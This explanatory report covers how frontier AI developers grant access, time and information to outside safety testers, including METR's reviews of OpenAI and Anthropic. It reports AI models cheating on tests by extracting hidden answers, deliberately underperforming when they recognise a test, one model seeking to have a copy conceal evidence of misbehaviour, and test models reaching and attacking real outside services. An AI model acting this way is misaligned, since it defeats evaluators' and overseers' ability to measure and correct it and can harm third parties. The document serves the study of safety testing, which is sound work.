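# How AI developers respond to outside testers of frontier models, and what their responses show

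## Who tests frontier AI models from outside, and what does a test protocol fix?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test them for dangerous abilities before release. Since 2023 some developers have also let other organisations do so. An outside tester, or third-party evaluator, is a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices.

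AI developers, like companies in other industries, have to judge the safety of products they want to release on time and ahead of their rivals. An outside tester has less at stake and may know more about a specialist subject such as virology. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But an unreleased model sits on the developer's servers, and nobody outside can use it without permission, so most of this testing happens by invitation. A test protocol sets the agreed terms: which model the tester gets, with what access, for how long, by what method, in what environment, and with what scoring and reporting. A tester who wants other terms has to ask, and the developer can agree, agree in part or refuse. These responses are worth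 studying because outsiders see little of how a developer treats safety from day to day, although a refusal can also have ordinary causes, such as cost or the risk of a leak.

### The testers

The best-known testers are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues an aim while hiding it from the people in charge. SecureBio measures how much a model could help someone do dangerous biology. Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave.

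Among the commercial testers, Irregular (Pattern Labs until 2025) specialises in cybersecurity. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Faculty, a London AI company, does safety testing alongside its consulting work.

Governments also test models through their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI *Safety* Institute until February 2025) tests how models could be misused in chemistry, biology and hacking, how well they can act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards are. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, argues that a state tester can also bring in national-security information. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards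 and Technology. CAISI tests models and works on the science of measurement, and it has published draft best practices for automated benchmark tests (NIST, 2026). Both countries belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that only a few dozen organisations worldwide test frontier AI models from outside, according to NPR's autumn 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

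### Testing, reviewing, investigating, auditing

People tend to call all of this work "auditing", but the term covers at least four different activities. After its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, METR clarified that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release the models. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

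Testing a model means running it on tasks and measuring what it does. UK AISI's methods include automated question sets, agent tasks, expert red teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous behaviour), and studies that compare people using the model with people using ordinary internet search. SecureBio, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Outside testers sometimes test a company's defences instead of a model. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

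A reviewer, by contrast, checks whether work the developer has already done holds up. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, calls this "confirmation". The term covers re-running selected tests, checking whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure, and tracing the reasoning from results to safety conclusions. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are one example. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes another. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that training, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the final procedure in response. The weakness of reviewing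 is that it depends on the developer's documents. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these describe how a safeguard was designed to work, which may differ from how it runs.

An incident investigator works from logs and other records of something that has already gone wrong, not from a designed test. METR conducted such an investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

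A compliance audit needs a standard to check against. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the standard. Hardly anyone does this yet for the safety of frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum put regulatory compliance outside the scope of its report, and UK AISI judged the science too young to certify any system as safe. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the European Union's AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of how companies run their evaluations, though the accompanying code of practice tells developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access. So a developer's statement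 that an outside organisation "tested" its model does not by itself show that anyone checked the company against a rule.

### What a protocol fixes, and who decides

| Term | What the two sides have to settle | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Early snapshot, near-final snapshot or release version | Developer |
| Safeguards | Filters and safety training on, off, or one copy of each | Developer, at the tester's request |
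| Reasoning text | Whether the tester can read the model's chain of thought | Developer, at the tester's request |
| Time and compute | Length of the testing window and amount of model use | Developer |
| Method | Tasks, tools and elicitation | Tester in an independent evaluation, developer in its own red-teaming campaign |
| Scoring | Answer keys, graders and points of comparison | Tester |
| Containment | Network limits, monitoring and conditions for stopping | Whoever runs the test environment, often the tester |
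| Publication | What appears, when, and after whose review | Tester writes, developer reviews and may hold a veto |

The right-hand column describes a tendency, and much of the evidence for it comes from one company. Brundage and colleagues found that access usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, including a clause that makes the terms of the agreement confidential. Testers also keep information confidential. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to it by a codename.

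Developers decide how much access outside testers get. By default, OpenAI offers them models that it intends to release, and it gives more access when it accepts that a test needs it. For GPT-5, testers in biology and cybersecurity ran the model with and without its safety measures. Several other groups could read its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. That text can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

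The release date mostly determines how much time testers get. UK AISI planned for three depths of testing: an automated pass of one to two weeks including checks and reporting, a standard round of one to two weeks with some manual work, and an intensive round of several weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outsiders often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio disclosed that it had agreed on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, but received four, and that it had cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio and other testers wrote through their association, the AI Evaluator Forum, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

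Testers have the most say over method and scoring, at least when the test is their own. A large part of the method is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through the wording of prompts, the software tools around the model and sometimes extra training. UK AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and the form of its results before it receives a model, partly because it has no time to design them afterwards. It also keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from those it scores, since tuning and grading on the same tasks would overstate the model's ability. SecureBio withholds some test items from everyone and gives developers only summary scores, so that developers cannot train a model to pass. For the same reason, a tester may ask the developer not to log its questions.

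Red-teaming campaigns work differently. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says the company defines the scope, chooses the testers, decides which models they use and sets the format of their reports. A reader who sees "external experts" in an announcement would need to check which arrangement applied.

Until recently, containment, the technical limits that keep a model under test away from systems outside the test, seemed a routine matter. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the models' cyber filters off, and models from OpenAI and another lab accessed real services outside the test. Irregular reported the same month that a mistake in its test environment had let OpenAI models reach the internet and attack a real website. Both testers ran their own environments, but only the developer could lower the safeguards. OpenAI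 (2026) responded by promising to review how it agrees on scope, assesses requests for internet access and sets stop conditions, which suggests that earlier protocols had left some of these points vague.

OpenAI's contracts require outside testers to get written approval before they publish, and OpenAI says it uses this review to check confidentiality and accuracy. SecureBio, an outside tester, lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable results. The two positions are compatible as long as OpenAI uses its approval only for the purposes it has stated.

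### From the 2023 pilots to testing by invitation

The testing described below up to 2024 is history, not a guide to current practice. METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. It later described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. METR tested several early versions of GPT-4 but could not train the model further. It never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged these gaps in its report on the model, and wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own training runs, before anyone could reliably judge the risks. Governments became involved in November 2023, when the UK institute began its work.

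In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked what developers did about safety, complained that the companies hardly used outside testers. METR seemed to have had no special access since the 2023 pilots, and the blog could find only one recent case of pre-release sharing, in which Google DeepMind gave UK AISI a Gemini model with its safety training in place and no option to train it further. Developers did consult outside experts, and OpenAI reported that more than 70 had helped it assess GPT-4o. AI Lab Watch did not accept red teaming as a substitute, because it estimated that a red-teamer explores a model for about ten hours, while an evaluation team brings tests that took some 10,000 hours to build. The complaint was soon out of date. About a year after its start UK AISI had run several pre-release tests, and in December 2024 OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited individual safety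 researchers to apply. When a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) asked who tested its models before release, OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR now counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among past partners in pilot risk assessments. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House document in which they pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Because the pledge is voluntary, outside testers still depend on an invitation from the developer.

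### One request, start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit tests AI models for hacking ability, and a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. The developer offers the nonprofit five working days with the release version, with its filters on and its chain of thought hidden. The nonprofit asks for ten days, access to the chain of thought, and a second copy of the model with the cyber filters off.

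The developer agrees to give the tester access to the chain of thought. It compromises on time, allowing seven days. It refuses to provide the unfiltered copy because the tester's servers have not passed a security review. The tester then offers to run that copy on the developer's machines, which would address the security concern, but the developer replies that it cannot arrange this before launch.

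The tester could withdraw at this point but goes ahead, cutting its 60 tasks to 40 by dropping the longest ones. The model solves 22, and its chain of thought shows that in three of the others it recognised the exercise as a test and stopped trying. The tester sends a draft to the developer, which asks for two deletions: the name of an internal tool and a paragraph about the shortened testing window. The tester removes the name but keeps the paragraph, because the shortened window limits what the result can support and is not a trade secret.

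The published report lists what the tester asked for and what it received. It gives 22 out of 40 as a lower bound on the model's score on these tasks with its filters on, and states that the tester could not measure the model with them off. The system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model, covers the test in one sentence, which says that an independent organisation tested the model for cyber risk before release.

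## What do testers ask to have changed, and how does it alter the result?

In a hacking test that runs for seven days instead of ten, with the model's filters on, the tester may miss a danger that exists (a false negative) or report one that does not (a false positive). Most of the changes testers ask for before a release guard against false negatives. Several also guard against false positives, so even a developer that cares only about its product's reputation has a reason to grant them.

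*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses published test reports, existing standards and the research literature to list what a developer could give a tester: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper draws only on public documents, so private arrangements may be better or worse than it suggests. Testers also negotiate containment and publication terms, but these have less effect on what a test measures.

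### More time and more runs

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given three weeks or less mostly find the obvious problems. They can run the tests they already have, but they usually cannot design new ones, build software around the model to bring out its abilities, or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. They are therefore likely to miss dangers. More time can also correct an overstated danger, because a tester who gets an alarming result can rerun the test and check whether a fault in the task caused it.

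A longer test ties up the developer's staff who supervise it and may delay the release. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so a tester who starts 20 business days earlier may examine a version quite different from the one the public gets. A short second round of testing on the final version would help, but it would mean more work for both sides.

A usage limit caps how often or how fast a tester can run the model. Suppose an AI agent deletes files its user wanted to keep in 1 run out of 200. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing this failure at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.995^n, which is about 39% for 100 runs and about 95% for 600. A tester limited to 100 runs would therefore more likely than not report finding nothing, even if it were as competent as a tester allowed 600.

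That report would be technically correct, but zero failures in 100 runs rules out only failure rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. That is six times the true rate of 0.5% in this example. A small sample can also make a failure look more common than it is. A tester who sees this failure within 100 runs will measure a rate of at least 1%, double the true one.

Extra time and higher usage limits are partly interchangeable. If each run takes two hours and the developer allows ten at once, 600 runs take 120 hours, or five days around the clock, not counting time to set up the test or read the results. If the developer allows sixty at once, the same runs take 20 hours. Using these runs to estimate how often the model fails in use assumes that it fails equally often in tests. If it behaves better whenever it recognises a test, even 6,000 runs would not establish its failure rate in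 use.

Test runs use computing power that the developer could otherwise sell or use for training. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given METR access and tokens, the units of text in which developers measure use. Showing testers the model's log-probabilities, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, would take less computing power than providing more runs. These give the probability of each possible next piece of text, so a tester can see that a dangerous short answer has a 0.5% chance without running the model until one appears. This helps much less with agents, whose failures may build up over hundreds of steps.

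### The model without safeguards, and its reasoning

When a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to or its safety training blocked the answer. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for a way to switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that reports results only with safeguards on may understate how dangerous its system would be once somebody found a way around them. Results from the unprotected version alone could overstate what an ordinary customer can get out of the product. Testers need both versions to work out how much difference the safeguards make.

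Of the changes testers ask for, access to a helpful-only model probably carries the clearest security risk. A dishonest tester, or a thief who has broken into an honest tester's systems, could use the model to plan a cyberattack. A tester's notes on how to get past the filters would also be valuable to attackers. There is also a risk of accidents like those in July 2026, when models with their cyber filters off reached real services.

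A developer gives up less by sharing the chain of thought. It may prefer to hide this text from competitors, who could train their own models on it, but the model itself stays on the developer's servers. With the chain of thought, the tester can often see whether a low score means that the model refused, held back on purpose or was unable to do the task. The tester can also catch a misleading high score, for instance when the reasoning shows the model copying the answer from a file that the tester forgot to hide.

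A model's chain of thought is only worth reading if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. In its summary of its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released that summer, METR (2026) credited OpenAI with avoiding such training, which would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. Testers cannot confirm this from the outside, so those who ask for the chain of thought also have reason to ask how the model was trained.

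### Information about training

METR's November 2025 test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how much a tester's conclusion can depend on information from the developer. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement on its predecessors, partly because it estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes (with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). METR also based its judgment on there having been no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or to the incentives in its training. A tester can't determine those incentives from the model's answers, so it has to rely on the developer for that part of the argument.

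Facts about training mostly help testers avoid missing dangers. A tester who knows that the training data included a lot of virology knows where to look. These facts can also show that a score overstates the model's ability because the model had already seen the test questions. Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets, since the same few organisations test for several competing companies and their staff could unintentionally pass know-how between them. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given testers more than a broad outline of its training data, such as which topics it had included or left out.

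A developer can also respond with a statement but no supporting evidence. In 2025 OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation takes little effort and reveals almost no confidential information. It has some value because a false statement would embarrass OpenAI if it came out, but METR could not check it as it could have checked full internal reports.

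### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group these concessions into three levels of access. AL1 is "black-box" access, in which the tester sends the model inputs and reads the outputs. AL2, or "grey-box" access, also includes log-probabilities and fine-tuning (further training, here on data the tester chooses). AL3, or "white-box" access, also lets the tester examine activations, the values the model computes internally as it processes a text, and gradients, which measure how a change in each of the model's internal settings would change the result.

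| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer explains | Time | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including training snapshots and a helpful-only version; read the chain of thought; switch filters on and off | Broad topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Misuse of the unprotected model; leaks about how to get past the filters |
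| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, control how it picks its next words, and see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Also tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Also reverse engineering of the model's size and design; leaks of fine-tuning data that brings out dangerous behaviour |
| AL3 | Also inspect activations and gradients, fine-tune towards any goal the tester defines, and examine the filters directly | Also detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | Also reconstruction of parts of the model, possibly its weights (the learned numbers that make it up); leaks of exact safeguard settings |

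Testers with higher levels of access can find things that those with lower levels cannot. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts do not, and white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour in openly available models that question-and-answer testing missed. More time does not make up for limited access. A tester could spend a year querying a model with a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, and never type the trigger. Access is also of little use without enough time. If a developer hands over its full internal reports three days before launch, nobody will have time to read them.

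Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 now. The tester can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record what each person did. Banks and drug companies admit inspectors under similar rules. This analogy is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure how often testers leak or how much harm a leak would do, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside testers who had tried white-box access on a closed frontier model. A developer that refuses AL3 on security grounds may therefore be right, though it is harder to see how security could justify refusing access to the chain of thought.

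The paper that proposes the levels matches them to three standards in the European Union's code of practice, with AL1 as the minimum, but acknowledges that other readings are possible. If its reading is right, even the minimum is demanding, because under the code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and few known tests have lasted nearly that long.

### The same runs under different scoring rules

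Even a tester with plenty of time and access has to decide what counts as a success. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

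METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

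| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempt discarded) | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Each rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may understate the danger, since a model that took the shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming work it did not do, although finding the hidden answer is arguably a worrying ability of its own. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval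 is so wide. A higher usage limit would have narrowed the intervals, but METR still would not have known which row to believe.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but a tester depends more on the developer when a measurement fails.

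Using a different scoring rule costs a developer almost no money and reveals almost nothing secret, but the new score can look less impressive to customers or cross a threshold that obliges the company to add safeguards. METR does not report that either side asked for a change of rule in this case. It published all three results, which seems the right way to handle such a dispute because readers can see how much depends on the choice of rule. The difficulty is unlikely to go away, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

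### What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with safeguards removed) and the raw chain of thought. It also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company too, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This model access is close to AL1, and the incident reports gave METR information it could not have got from any number of test runs.

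METR did not publish a list of its requests, the length of the test or the usage limits, and it does not mention any request that OpenAI refused. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI agreed to everything METR wanted or METR asked only for what it expected to get. METR does identify one question it could not answer under the arrangement: whether later models that misbehave less are really safer or have become better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. It says that checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide. This is a limit of this kind of testing, and METR does not present it as a refusal by OpenAI.

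The September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5 was more modest. Anthropic gave METR (2026) API access for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a set of conceptual arguments that tests a model's reasoning. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, such as a tendency to follow its developer's intentions.

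*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and a company called Frontier Design as outside testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the model remains far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was consistent with this. The word "consistent" is fair, but METR limited its own claims, so the testing doesn't amount to confirmation.

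### How long testers actually get

Ten business days is half of what the European code suggests, and yet it is longer than many testers have had. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected testing windows from public documents with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked the results, so individual entries may contain errors. A selection:

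| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported window |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
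| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may describe the same period, since 15 working days is three weeks. GPT-5 had the longest lead time of the cases here, with METR first getting access four weeks before release. That would be about 20 working days if access lasted until launch, but public documents do not show whether it did.

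These figures do not show a steady trend, and they leave out every test whose length nobody published. A week or two may be enough for a tester with a finished set of questions, as in UK AISI's automated round, but a short window becomes a problem when a model requires new experiments. Apollo Research received two versions of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. This is the clearest case on the list in which a lack of time seems to have decided the outcome, though miclchen does not record whether Apollo asked for more.

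Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, also complain that developers demand very fast turnarounds and limit what testers learn about the models. They base this on Charnock and colleagues and the AEF-1 standard, so their paper adds little independent evidence. Anthropic's own description of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests is stronger evidence, because the company had no reason to exaggerate the problem. UK AISI received that model seven days before launch, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice".

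Almost all of this evidence concerns what testers received rather than what they requested. A three-day window might be what the tester asked for, the most it could staff, or what remained after the developer refused a longer one. SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra is a rare case in which the public can compare the time agreed with the time received, but even there outsiders don't know how many days SecureBio originally wanted.

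## How have developers answered criticism of their own tests and risk reports?

Reviews leave a clearer record of requests and answers than tests do, because the reviewer gives the developer a list of faults and can later check which ones it fixed. The best-documented cases are METR's reviews for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI asked METR and others to criticise one set of experiments in 2025. Anthropic has had METR review its risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

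### OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI explains that it cannot withdraw a downloadable model or add safeguards to it after release. It therefore trained a copy of the larger model to be dangerous, a process it calls malicious fine-tuning, and used the copy to test whether an attacker could raise the model's abilities in biology or hacking to "High", a danger level in OpenAI's safety framework.

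METR (2025) and the other reviewers saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, that improved the elicitation or added an evaluation, and that were feasible within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

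METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA, so a model's result on that test could determine whether it counted as High.

| High-urgency recommendation | What OpenAI did, according to METR | What OpenAI reported |
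|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are robust | Reran all models on a corrected version, because the earlier one had overstated performance | Checked for refusals, added training data and a similar new test |
| Train on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors | Tested similar data in training and added the findings to its paper |
| Show how scores rise with more computing at test time | Published this for one test | Added plots for both biology and hacking |
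| State what computing power, skill and data the attacker has | Defined this in its paper | Defined this, and left cost estimates for later |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse | Reported refusal rates before and after the training |
| Publish and justify the criteria for High | Explained why ProtocolQA mattered, but did not publish the criteria | Clarified the criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required test |

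METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. The two accounts differ slightly on the plots and more seriously on the criteria. OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (set in advance) for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

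There is a reasonable case for using judgment here, since a single benchmark can mislead. But outsiders cannot confirm that a secret threshold stayed the same after the developer saw the scores. METR suggested that OpenAI could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it showed them to the public or to reviewers before each evaluation.

OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional evaluations, and one of three requests for information. METR marked its one suggestion on safeguards as not implemented. The difference may come from the disputed criteria, which OpenAI listed among its completed changes.

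OpenAI also published three refusals, without saying which reviewer had made each recommendation:

- One reviewer wanted OpenAI to run the model several times on each task and keep the best answer, in every evaluation. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same safety signal, and said that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
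- OpenAI also declined to measure how far an open model could fill in where a closed model refuses. Its closed models had hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so it thought the comparison would reveal little about malicious ones.

These reasons are specific enough for another expert to dispute, but they don't cover all the METR recommendations that OpenAI didn't adopt. If OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, at least five of the other eight have no published reason, even if all three refusals that OpenAI explained publicly concerned METR's advice. METR reports that OpenAI explained its refusals privately.

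Revising ProtocolQA changed its scores, because the earlier version had made models look better than they were. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that a recommendation changed the overall conclusion. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's researchers found that the maliciously trained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, which was itself below High in both subjects, and that this contributed to the decision to release. There is no before-and-after comparison, because METR commented on a trial with o4-mini and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards. On one set of hacking exercises, the trained model came within three percentage points of o3, but outsiders don't know how far o3 was from the High threshold because the criteria are unpublished.

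METR published its account about eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI first had METR remove the part of its discussion of the disputed criteria that compared the published paper with the confidential draft.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

The gpt-oss review concerned an experiment that OpenAI could still change, whereas Anthropic asked METR to judge an argument about models already in use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) presented the exercise as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. The report considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of future models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

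METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared over about ten weeks. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomous ability. Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers. By the time it finished, METR had interviewed only one employee, which is a weak check on the company, and had noticed no substantial inconsistency.

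METR then asked for more detail on five matters. The most useful answer concerned whether training had pushed the models to make their chain of thought look harmless. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in another model's system card.

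Anthropic's correction is probably the best example of responsiveness in these reviews, because the original statement had made Anthropic's case look stronger and METR could not have discovered the error by running the model. The episode also shows that a company can give an attestation in good faith and still be wrong about its own training.

On the other four matters, Anthropic gave METR evidence about the accuracy of its monitoring and about a deceptive "persona" that appeared in early versions of the model. It said it had received no internal reports of violations of its safety policy relating to sabotage. It also explained how it estimated the growth in computing power between models, first briefly and then in more detail, though METR could not directly verify the estimates.

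METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but three significant disagreements remained. METR thought a model could learn to hide bad aims without ever reasoning about them in words. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that its behaviour tests still worked if the model recognised them as tests. Finally, it found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage, which matters because even a fairly weak model might be capable of an easy form.

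### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic shared its next sabotage report with METR on 11 February 2026, six days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the model the report covered, so METR's review could not influence the release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted text, another internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

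METR again objected that the model might behave well because it recognised a test. It also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. In its own time-horizon tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different software and detection methods for the two models.

Some of Anthropic's private answers persuaded METR. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that a basic human review suggested those tasks were no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also told METR that one of its tests of covert behaviour had methodological flaws and that Opus 4.6 probably scored lower than reported. METR became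 slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

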